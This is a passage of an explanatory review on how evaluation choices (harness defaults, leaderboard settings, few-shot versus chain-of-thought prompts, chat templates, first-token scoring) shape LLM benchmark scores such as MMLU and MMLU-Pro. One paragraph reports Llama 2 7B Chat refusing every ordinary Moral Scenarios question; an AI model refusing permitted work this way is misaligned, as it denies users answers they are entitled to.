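A team testing a model on twenty benchmarks would normally have to write twenty prompts and scoring programs. EleutherAI's harness, which Gao and colleagues released in 2021 as a framework for few-shot language model evaluation, comes with prompts and scoring programs already written. Users can change a prompt by editing one line of a configuration file, but if they don't, they get the prompt and scoring rule its developers chose.

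In these choices, Biderman and colleagues rank the agreed practice of model developers first, a benchmark's official procedure second, and common practice among people who test models third. They put developers first partly because many large models are closed, which forces others to copy the developers' methods. They also say that developers are harder to persuade than testers, usually know best how to test new models, and are so influential that many users will follow them anyway.

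The harness's defaults came from model reports, and new reports then based their methods on the harness. For example, EleutherAI replaced OpenAI's division by the number of tokens with division by the length of the text, and Meta then adopted this change for LLaMA. Such changes are easy to miss. According to Biderman and colleagues, many papers trace their methods to the GPT-3 paper, but its appendix doesn't include the adjustments that later became common.

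Stanford's HELM also came with preset prompts, usually with five examples. Zheng and colleagues note that it mainly prompts models to answer without a chain of thought. HELM and the harness both made direct answers the easiest option for anyone testing a new model, though neither required them.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, Hugging Face used the harness to run a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. It tested open models on spare computers in the company's cluster and published the scores. This removed the need to copy numbers from reports, since the same software ran every model. It also meant that one organisation decided the number of shots for everyone. Gu and colleagues list these settings:

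| Benchmark | Shots on the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25 |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 10 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun or gap refers to) | 5 |

These numbers were conventions too. HELM, for instance, included no examples in its HellaSwag prompts. A common setting makes a ranking fair in that every model gets the same prompt, but it can still favour models that happen to suit that prompt.

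Developers can also fine-tune a model to match a leaderboard's format. Biderman and colleagues report that some people did this, matching even the separators that a particular version of the harness put between parts of the prompt. That can raise a model's score without teaching it anything about science or history.

### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

Soon after the leaderboard opened, users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores were far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated and found three implementations of MMLU: the original code, which Meta had adapted, and the versions in HELM and EleutherAI's harness. All three gave the model five examples, but their prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM began the prompt with a sentence naming the subject, which the harness left out. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before each question, and the harness also put "Choices:"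 before the options.

The three implementations differed more in how they scored answers. The original code compared the probabilities of the answer letters, HELM had the model write the letter, and the harness compared the log-likelihoods of whole options, such as "B. Bolivia".

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
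| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original code gave LLaMA-65B 63.6%, almost exactly the 63.4% in Meta's paper, so Meta had not inflated its score. LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower in the harness, but Falcon-40B scored only 3 points lower and moved from third place to first. Falcon-7B came last under the original code but ahead of LLaMA-7B in the harness. The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 38 points under the original code to 19 in the harness.

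Comparing whole options is a better explanation than the wording of the prompts, because the probability of a long text depends on much more than whether it answers the question. The wording is unlikely to be the main cause, since the original code and HELM also worded their prompts differently from each other, and their scores never differ by more than 2.4 points. But the harness was also the only program that left out the subject, and the experiment did not test that change separately.

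A developer could easily misread such a score. Hugging Face gives the example of someone who trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, tests it with the harness and compares the result with the published score. The copy would seem about 15 points worse, and its developer might look for a training mistake that didn't exist.

While Hugging Face was investigating, volunteers changed the harness to follow the original MMLU code, and the company began retesting every model on the leaderboard. The scores became more uniform, but the difference had come to light only through a public dispute about a well-known model. A smaller gap, or one on a less popular benchmark, might have gone unnoticed.

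### Several tests under one name

"Five-shot MMLU" referred to several different procedures. By the end of 2023, LLaMA-65B had at least five published scores under that name: 63.4% in Meta's paper, the three from Hugging Face, and 60.1% from Zheng and colleagues, who let the model write freely and then searched the output for a letter. Their score for GPT-3 differed even more from the established one, at 34.3% instead of 43.9%. They used the version that OpenAI still offered in 2023, so the model may have changed as well as the procedure.

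ARC-Challenge had no official few-shot prompt, and its scores varied even more. Gu and colleagues collected scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, several model papers and Meta's description of Llama 3 (its model card). The next table shows two of the models, with scores from their own standard, OLMES, in the last row:

| Source | Shots | Format | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 |
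| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Probably cloze | 48.8 | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | 49.4 | – |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Multiple-choice | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | Multiple-choice | 67.3 | 79.3 |

Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's model card, both with 25 examples. The formats differed, and lettered options help models that can use them. The choice of format also affects how much Llama 3 appears to improve on Llama 2. It leads the larger Llama 2 model by less than 1 point on the leaderboard and by 11 points in the model card.

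The number of examples seems to matter much less once the options have letters. OLMES gives five examples instead of 25, and both models score within 1 point of Meta's figures. A reader who sees only "25-shot ARC-Challenge" therefore doesn't know whether the options had letters, which matters more than the number of examples.

Many reports omitted the prompt format. Biderman and colleagues compared published scores with their own results and concluded that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models had probably used MMLU-style prompts for ARC as well, without documenting it. MMLU's format had apparently spread to ARC, so the same benchmark name now covered both that format and the cloze format used for GPT-3.

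Google's Gemini models caused similar confusion. Google reported a five-shot MMLU score of 71.8% for Gemini Pro, but Akter and colleagues measured 65.22% in 2023. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, ran the test again in 2024 and got 70.0%, much closer to Google's figure. The lower score from Akter and colleagues was therefore not good evidence that Google had exaggerated.

Google's comparison between its larger Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 was more misleading. It set Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04%, from a special chain-of-thought method, against the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 using ordinary five-shot prompts. With that older method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, almost 3 points below GPT-4.

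Stanford CRFM compared its own MMLU scores from HELM with the scores developers reported for 25 models. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower in HELM, by 3.1 points on average and 5.0 at most. Of the 17 open models, 16 came within 2 points of the reported score, and most scored slightly higher in HELM.

Companies with closed models may have chosen more flattering prompts, but the pattern has other possible explanations. HELM had to change its prompts for Claude, some companies had tested internal versions that outsiders couldn't use, and HELM required the model to write the answer letter. The comparison does show that readers should not take a lead of 2 or 3 points seriously when the two scores come from different companies.

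### OLMES and HELM's published prompts

OLMES tries to solve the problem by fixing every choice before anyone runs a test. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and sets these details:

- **Examples:** Every benchmark has five fixed examples. For the others, Gu and colleagues followed MMLU's model of a fixed set, but picked the examples by hand, so that the correct answers are spread over the letters and a model doesn't see A four times out of five.
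- **Wording:** Most prompts use "Question:" and "Answer:". Each option letter has a space before it, so that the letter in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token.
- **Questions:** If a benchmark other than MMLU has more than 1,500 questions, the software uses a fixed random sample of 1,000.
- **Cloze scoring:** Each benchmark has one scoring rule. For ARC-Challenge it is division by the unconditional probability, and for HellaSwag and MMLU it is division by characters.

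The scoring rules are a compromise, because the best rule for a benchmark can vary between models. Gu and colleagues compared their choices with the best rule for each of the fifteen models they tested. The average loss was at most only 1.1 points on any benchmark, and in exchange readers know which rule produced a score. However, the standard covers only multiple-choice questions, and testers cannot use its cloze scoring on services that return only text.

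HELM's MMLU leaderboard also works with those services. It gives every model the same five examples per subject and covers all 57 subjects. Two earlier HELM versions tested only five subjects, such as abstract algebra and US foreign policy, and their scores often differ from the scores on all 57. The leaderboard also publishes every prompt and answer, so readers can look into a surprisingly low score.

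Published prompts can still differ between models. Stanford CRFM had to add an instruction for Claude 3, which otherwise replied in full sentences, and adapt the prompt for Claude 2 to the layout Anthropic required. But readers can see these exceptions and judge whether they matter, which they cannot do with most company reports.

Both remedies were still in use in 2026. The tests of Open-1B used OLMES, and *Position* used HELM's MMLU leaderboard. But neither remedy has replaced the companies' own procedures.

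## Why were instruction-tuned models still tested this way?

An instruction-tuned model doesn't need solved examples to understand the task, because a tester can tell it to choose one of the options. Developers still used the prompts they had written for base models. They wanted to check that the extra training hadn't made the model worse and to compare its scores with older ones.

### Looking for lost abilities

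OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on replies people wrote, and then on people's rankings of the model's outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) judged the result mainly by asking people which replies they preferred. People chose InstructGPT's replies over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions.

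OpenAI also ran InstructGPT on older datasets, including DROP, HellaSwag and RTE, but not on MMLU. The aim was to check for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes from training a model to behave as people want. A large loss would give developers a reason to keep using models without that training.

The procedure was close to the one for GPT-3. A prompt could start with an instruction, such as to answer from the passage above, and it had either no solved examples or, on most datasets, between 2 and 15. The software cut written answers off at the first line break and compared listed options by their average log-likelihood per token. These are some of the results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters:

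| Dataset | GPT-3, no examples | InstructGPT, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | InstructGPT, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 56.3 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | 38.9 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

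On DROP, InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 by 12 points with no examples in the prompt, but by only 2 points with four. Four passages on other subjects cannot teach a model to read, so most of the 12-point gap probably came from the form of InstructGPT's answers. Extra words lower an answer's F1 score, and a model trained to write helpful replies is likely to add some. With examples, the gap on SQuAD v2 disappeared, but InstructGPT still trailed by 3 points on translation.

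OpenAI also trained a version of the model without mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage. Even with examples in the prompt, it scored 52.0 on SQuAD v2, almost 18 points below GPT-3. The InstructGPT scores in the table come from the version trained with that text mixed in. The people who rated replies had no strong preference between the two versions, so human ratings alone would probably not have revealed the drop.

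These datasets were much less useful for judging how well InstructGPT served its users, because they mostly contain classification and question-answering tasks. Only about 18% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were tasks of this kind. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

### MMLU in the GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 reports

GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU came from the base model, not the chat model. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, gave the base model five examples and had it answer with only a letter. They used the chat model for a separate set of exams written for people, and let it write an explanation before it chose a letter.

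They also ran the multiple-choice parts of those exams on both versions of GPT-4. The base model averaged 73.7% and the chat model 74.0%. This suggests that chat training reduced GPT-4's exam ability little, if at all, and makes the base model's MMLU score a reasonable guide to what the chat model knew. It doesn't show how often a user of the chat model would have received a correct answer.

Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), covers models from before and after the final training. A note marks some coding and translation results as coming from finished models. The MMLU results are not marked this way, so Google probably ran that test on base models too.

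Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with ordinary five-shot prompts and 90.04% with a method that added both reasoning and a check for agreement between answers. The model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question, and the software counted how many reached the same answer. If agreement was above a threshold that Google had set on MMLU's validation questions, the software used that answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without any reasoning, so the method still relied partly on direct answers.

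Google also ran GPT-4 with the 32-sample method, through OpenAI's paid service:

| Model | Five shots, no reasoning | 32 chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 90.04 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 87.29 |

Gemini Ultra trails with five shots but leads by about the same margin when both models use the 32-sample method. Google announced it as the first model to reach the level of human experts on MMLU, which is estimated at 89.8%. It reaches that level only when it uses 32 chains of thought.

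Meta still tested its chat models in the few-shot direct-answer format. The main results table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares only instruction-tuned models, and has one row for five-shot MMLU and another for MMLU with no examples and a chain of thought. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 87.3% on the first and 88.6% on the second.

| Model | Version tested | Examples | Reasoning before the answer | MMLU |
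|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Base | 5 | No | 86.4 |
| Gemini Ultra | Probably base | 5 | No | 83.7 |
| Gemini Ultra | Probably base | Not stated | Yes, 32 samples | 90.04 |
| Llama 3 405B | Instruction-tuned | 5 | No | 87.3 |
| Llama 3 405B | Instruction-tuned | 0 | Yes | 88.6 |

For other benchmarks in the same table, Meta's prompts included eight examples with reasoning for GSM8K, five with reasoning for the harder MMLU-Pro, and none for ARC-Challenge. Meta tested the same instruction-tuned models throughout, and they need no more help with school mathematics than with school science, so only the custom for each benchmark explains the different numbers of examples.

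### Why developers kept the old settings

Developers kept using few-shot direct-answer prompts mainly so they could compare scores. Google and Meta had already shown what their models could do at their best by testing them with written reasoning, but they still needed five-shot scores to compare with those other developers had published. In Google's table, four of the seven other models have only a five-shot MMLU score without reasoning. Without Gemini Ultra's 83.7%, Google would have had no comparable score for those four.

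A better scientific reason is to check whether instruction training made a model lose abilities, which requires the same test before and after. A base model may not respond properly to a plain instruction, but a chat model can usually follow a pattern of solved examples, so a few-shot prompt is one of the few tests that work for both. However, a lower score can come from a change in how the model words its answers rather than a lost ability, as it probably did for InstructGPT on DROP.

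Testing every model the same way was also convenient. The Open LLM Leaderboard listed base and chat models together and gave them all the same prompts, so nobody had to decide which instruction would suit each chat model. This made the ranking easier to run and gave developers less room to choose prompts that raised their models' scores, but it gave chat models input unlike the conversations they had been trained on.

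Habit is harder to prove as a cause, but OpenAI named it in 2024 when it published a small library of tests called *simple-evals*. The notes describe few-shot prompts and prompts that assign the model a role, such as expert programmer, as "carryovers from evaluating base models". OpenAI recommended using a short instruction, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", with no examples, and letting the model reason before it answers. It argued that this better reflects a model's performance in realistic use.

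OpenAI didn't drop the old practice entirely. The results table in *simple-evals* still uses three examples for DROP.

### Old and new scores in one table

The same table has a more serious problem. OpenAI ran its own models with its new prompts but copied other developers' scores into a block labelled "Other Models (Reported)", which gives the prompt for every model as "unknown". That block lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 86.8% on MMLU.

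Other reports reveal some of these prompts. The 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B is Meta's score with a chain of thought and no examples. (Meta's report calls the 3.1 models "Llama 3".) The 83.7% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is Google's five-shot score without reasoning. The two scores are almost 5 points apart, and the table doesn't show that they come from different prompting methods.

OpenAI's table lists Llama 3.1 70B at 82.0%, which matches neither the 83.6% Meta reported with five shots nor the 86.0% it reported with reasoning. The table puts the 405B model 6.6 points ahead of the 70B model, but in Meta's tests it led by 3.7 points without reasoning and 2.6 with it.

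These numbers also appear in *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on the Chinese GLM-4 model. It lists MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 84.7% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and 86.7% for the April 2024 version. Both Turbo versions' scores match those in *simple-evals* on all four benchmarks that the two tables share, so they almost certainly come from OpenAI's new prompts. GPT-4's score belongs to a base model that picked a letter after five examples, while the Turbo scores belong to chat models that saw no examples and reasoned before answering. A reader who didn't know this would conclude that GPT-4 Turbo was at first slightly worse than GPT-4 and then slightly better.

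### What changes when the model expects a conversation

The standard MMLU prompt lacks the markers that a chat template puts around each message, and it looks nothing like the conversations a chat model was trained on. The model can often continue the prompt anyway, because its later training builds on what it learned in pretraining.

Adding the template creates another difficulty, because "Answer:" now ends the user's message and is followed by a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model therefore starts a reply, which can begin in many ways, instead of completing a line.

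The tester also has to decide where to put the solved examples. They can all go into one user message, together with the new question. Or the software can present them as an earlier conversation, in which the user asked each example question and the assistant replied with a single letter:

| Prompt | Where the solved examples go | What comes just before the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No template | In one running text | The word "Answer:" |
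| Template, one block | In the user's only message | A marker that opens the assistant's reply |
| Template, past turns | In earlier questions and replies | A marker that opens the assistant's reply |

When the five examples are formatted as past turns, the assistant has already replied five times with a bare letter, so another letter is the natural next reply. The cue is weaker when the examples are in one block, because the letters are then only part of the user's message.

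An extra or missing space can change a model's score, as *Mind the Gap* showed. The harness normally puts a space between "Answer:" and the answer, but a template may already handle the spacing, so the software may look up the letter with the wrong spacing.

Many commercial chat services don't return probabilities, so a closed chat model's five-shot MMLU score is often based on its written answers, even if the score listed next to it was obtained by comparing probabilities.

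### When the first token is not the answer

The usual MMLU scoring rule compares the probabilities of the option letters at the first token, but a chat model might start with "Sure" or "The correct answer is", or refuse to answer. The most probable letter at that point may differ from the one the model chooses in its reply.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable first letter differs from the option it chooses in its written reply. They gave six chat models MMLU questions with no examples and told them to answer with only a single letter. For each question, they recorded the most probable letter at the first token, then let the model write its reply. They trained a separate model on labelled replies to identify the option each reply chose.

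A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers added Google's Gemma model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, used the same instruction, and the Gemma row here comes from their tests:

| Model | First token and reply disagree | Accuracy of replies | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
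| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Gemma's first-token score was barely better than guessing, although its written replies were right about half the time. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter came two tokens too late for the scoring rule. The Llama 2 models always began with a space token. When the researchers looked for the letter at the second token for Llama 2 and at the third for Gemma, the choices became slightly more consistent, but the written replies were still more reliable.

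A chat model's first token and its written reply can often give different answers without much effect on its accuracy score. For Llama 2 7B Chat, they differed on half the questions, but the first-token score was only 6 points lower, because on many questions both answers were wrong, and on some the first token was right and the reply wrong. For Mixtral, they differed on 9% of questions and the two scores were almost the same. First-token scoring can therefore estimate a chat model's overall accuracy well and still give the wrong result on many individual questions, which matters to anyone using the results to find out which questions a model gets wrong.

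Refusals can make written replies score lower than the letter comparison. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject, apparently because of its safety training. Its written replies scored zero, while the letter comparison still gave it an answer for every question. The letter comparison might be preferable for testing what the model has learned, but it doesn't show the refusals that people using the model would encounter.

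First-token choices were also less consistent than written replies. *Look at the Text* shuffled the answer options and measured how much each model's choices varied. On its scale, 0 means the model always chose the same answer, and 2 means its choices were spread evenly over four answers. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 1.04 with the first token and 0.68 with its written replies, and Gemma scored 0.87 and 0.56. Both methods gave 0.52 for the newer Mistral model, whose replies usually start with the answer letter.

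None of these MMLU tests had examples in the prompt, so the disagreement may be smaller with the usual five. But an example can also distort the result. In a test with survey questions about public issues, Wang and colleagues showed the models a dummy question whose answer was C. Llama 2 70B Chat then favoured C at the first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly. Five proper MMLU examples with different letters should have a weaker effect, because the dummy question had no real content and opinion questions have no right answer.

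*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, examines how a newer model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, begins its solutions to GSM8K problems. The instruction-tuned version gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, which leaves only 0.005 for all other openings. The researchers then forced the base and instruction-tuned versions to start with less likely tokens. The base model's accuracy fell from 70.0% with its most likely first token to 55.3% with its twentieth most likely, but the instruction-tuned model's accuracy hardly changed.

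For the instruction-tuned model, then, the first token mostly reflects style. GSM8K problems don't have lettered options, and asking for a single letter would change the most likely first token. But if "The" were just as likely to come first in a chat model's answers to multiple-choice questions, the software would be comparing four letters that together have at most 0.5% of the probability.

### Chat templates in the leaderboard and the harness

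Support for chat templates came late. In February 2024, using them in EleutherAI's harness still required an experimental branch of the code. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) used that branch to test seven chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with and without their templates.

The test was IFEval, whose 541 prompts give instructions that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or replying in a particular data format. Every model did better with its template. Zephyr-7b-beta had the lowest score and the largest gain, at 39%, while the margins of error were only about 3 to 4 points.

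The article's author doubted, with good reason, that the effect would be as large on other kinds of test. On IFEval, a model has to write a full reply that follows detailed instructions, as its chat training prepared it to do. On MMLU, the software may only compare the probabilities the model gives to four answer letters after a series of solved examples. A template could help much less there, or even hurt if it makes the model more likely to start with a phrase instead of a letter. IFEval scores therefore cannot be used to correct old MMLU scores from tests without templates.

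The Open LLM Leaderboard had added chat templates by September 2024, so its earlier scores for chat models came from a different test than its later ones, even for models that had not changed.

In 2026, the harness still uses chat templates only if the user switches them on, according to *Chat Templates*, a guide in its documentation. The harness then turns solved examples into earlier turns of the conversation, unless the user chooses a single block, and removes the extra space before the answer. The user can also add a general instruction at the start.

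Another setting lets the tester write the first words of the model's reply, such as "The answer is:". This makes the answer letter a natural next token again, which removes much of the problem with opening phrases. The setting also stops the model from reasoning before it answers, so the result is still a direct-answer score.

MMLU and similar tests that compare probabilities don't run on services that accept only a list of chat messages, but they do run on those that accept plain text and return probabilities. The harness can then apply the chat template before it sends the text. A tester who has the model's weights can run the tests with or without the template.

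"Five-shot MMLU" is even less precise for a chat model than for a base model, because a reader also needs to know whether the tester used the chat template, how the examples were arranged, and whether the score came from probabilities or written answers.

### What the old format still got right

Despite these problems, many chat models do well in the old format. A strong chat model can still continue a pattern of questions and answer letters. Meta's table has MMLU scores both with and without reasoning for nine instruction-tuned models. The two scores differed by no more than 3.6 points for any model, and four models scored higher with five examples and no reasoning, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 89.9% that way and 88.3% with reasoning.

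The old format is therefore a reasonable way to compare strong models' knowledge. But a tester cannot tell from the score alone whether a model is like Mixtral, whose first token and reply usually agree, or like Gemma 7B, which lost 20 points because it tends to write "Answer:" first. The tester can find out by reading a sample of the written replies, which takes little effort.

Since 2024, tests of finished models have increasingly used no examples and let the model reason before it answers, as OpenAI recommended. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 reason before they reply, so a test that asks for only the answer letter would leave out much of what their developers trained them to do. But some instruction-tuned models, such as the MobileMoE models in 2026, were still given five-shot tests.

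## What does the format hide, and what does it measure well?

GPT-3's mathematics scores on MMLU in 2020 did not show whether the model lacked the skill or only the chance to write out its working. In 2022, researchers began to test these two explanations by giving a model the same questions twice, once for a direct answer and once with written reasoning.

### The first comparisons

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used few-shot direct answering as their baseline, then added a written solution to each example in the prompt.

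This table shows some results for the largest PaLM model and for a later version of GPT-3:

| Benchmark | GPT-3, direct | GPT-3, reasoning | PaLM, direct | PaLM, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.6 | 46.9 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| MultiArith (problems with several steps) | 33.8 | 91.7 | 42.2 | 94.7 |
| SingleOp (problems with one step) | 90.9 | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.5 | 73.5 | 78.1 | 79.9 |

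Reasoning helped most with problems that take several steps and did not help with one-step problems. GPT-3's arithmetic scores from 2020 were an early sign of this, since they were low wherever the answer depended on an intermediate result. In school mathematics, much of the difficulty seems to have come from having no room to write out the steps, although the worked examples may also have taught the models part of the method.

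Direct answers also hid how much the models improved with size. On GSM8K, PaLM's direct-answer score rose from 4.9% with 8 billion parameters to 17.9% with 540 billion, while its score with reasoning rose from 4.1% to 56.9%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the standard prompt gives only "a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". A model can score higher with direct answers than with reasoning, as GPT-3 did on CommonsenseQA, but neither score is necessarily the best it can do.

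They also tried to find out why reasoning helps, using LaMDA, another Google model:

| What LaMDA wrote | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 6.5 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3 |

Writing dots before the answer gave the model extra tokens, and so extra computation, but no useful information. This didn't improve its answers, and neither did writing an explanation after the answer. To improve, the model had to write out the steps first and then use them to reach the answer.

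Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench. Many of these tasks involve some calculation even though they don't look like mathematics. In one, the model reads a series of movements and has to decide whether they lead back to the start. In a made-up example, a person takes 4 steps forward, turns around and takes 3 steps. To answer yes or no, the model has to keep a running total of the steps.

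### Which questions gain from reasoning

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, used published results to check the common assumption that written reasoning helps with almost any hard question. Among all 4,642 papers from three research conferences that year, they found 110 with a total of 1,218 comparisons between a chain of thought and direct answers on the same model and dataset. When a paper had tried several prompts of either kind, they used the best score for each kind.

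Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average across these three groups rose from 45.5% to 56.9% with reasoning. On all other tasks, including translation, text classification and common sense, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Published results can be a biased sample, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets themselves. These are the average scores with no examples in the prompt:

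| Kind of question | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning, such as solving a murder mystery | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The largest gains on single datasets were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. Adding examples to the prompts sometimes changed the size of the gain but had little effect on which datasets improved.

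The paper tested whether each model's gain on each dataset in the last three groups of the table was larger than chance could explain. Only 59 gains, about a third, passed, and 26 of those were on MMLU or the harder MMLU-Pro.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The average gain on soft reasoning questions was small, but reasoning clearly helped two of the strongest models in the test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which each gained 8.1 points. Qwen 2 7B lost 5 points.

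### Making a plan and carrying it out

A model might benefit from reasoning because it helps find a method or because it helps carry one out. Sprague and colleagues tested the two separately. One GSM8K problem involves a report of 48 people that is 20% too high. A program that solves it could be a single line:

```
people = 48 / 1.20
```

They had the models write a program like this for each mathematics problem and a set of formal rules for each logic problem. In one version, the model then answered directly from this plan. In another, it worked through the plan in steps, and in a third, ordinary software ran the plan.

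When models answered directly from only a plan, they still did much worse on many datasets than when they reasoned step by step. Running the plan with software usually gave the best results. So written reasoning seems to help mainly with the calculation, and a calculator or a short program is often better at that. A model can get a low direct-answer score in mathematics even if it knows how to set up the problem.

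### How an average hides the gain

Sprague and colleagues split MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The group with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning. On the other questions, direct answers were about as accurate as answers with reasoning.

This is a simple way to find calculations, but it can't be used to sort questions in advance, because the sign may appear only after the model starts to reason. It also misses calculations that a model describes in words.

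A benchmark with many subjects can make a large gain look small. Suppose that 12% of the questions need calculation and that reasoning raises the score on them by 30 points, from 50% to 80%. If the other 88% don't change, the overall gain is

$$0.12 \times 30 + 0.88 \times 0 = 3.6 \text{ points}$$

On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, this would be about 500 more correct answers, nearly all in a few subjects. Small losses elsewhere could hide even that. If reasoning lowered the score on the remaining questions by 4 points, the overall change would be

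$$0.12 \times 30 - 0.88 \times 4 = 0.08 \text{ points}$$

The two MMLU scores would then be almost identical, although the model would calculate far better when it could write out its working. A small gap between overall scores is therefore weak evidence that the prompts are interchangeable. Scores for each subject would show the difference.

### MMLU-Pro

A benchmark with more questions that need working out shows the effect much more clearly. To build *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of eight smaller models could answer, including 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added harder science and engineering problems and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The benchmark has 12,032 questions.

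They tested five models on both benchmarks, with and without reasoning:

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

Reasoning before answering changed GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 19.1 on MMLU-Pro. It lowered the MMLU scores of the base models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by almost 4 points each, but raised their scores on MMLU-Pro.

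The prompt also changes how models compare. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-3 Medium, a much smaller model from Microsoft, are less than 1 point apart when they answer directly, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by 8 points when they reason first. A developer who looked only at the direct scores could think the smaller model had caught up.

MMLU and MMLU-Pro also differ in the number of answer options and the sources of their questions, which could explain part of the contrast between them. But each model's two MMLU-Pro scores come from the same questions, so most of the gap between those scores must come from the prompts.

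Written reasoning also helps a tester see why an answer is wrong, when a direct answer would show only the wrong letter or number. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. Wei and colleagues had earlier reviewed 50 wrong answers from LaMDA and found that in 46% of them the reasoning was almost right, with only a slip such as a missing step.

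Reading a model's chain of thought also has limits, because the model may not have reached its answer in the way the text suggests. Wei and colleagues left open how much a chain of thought reveals about the computation behind an answer.

### Extra computation

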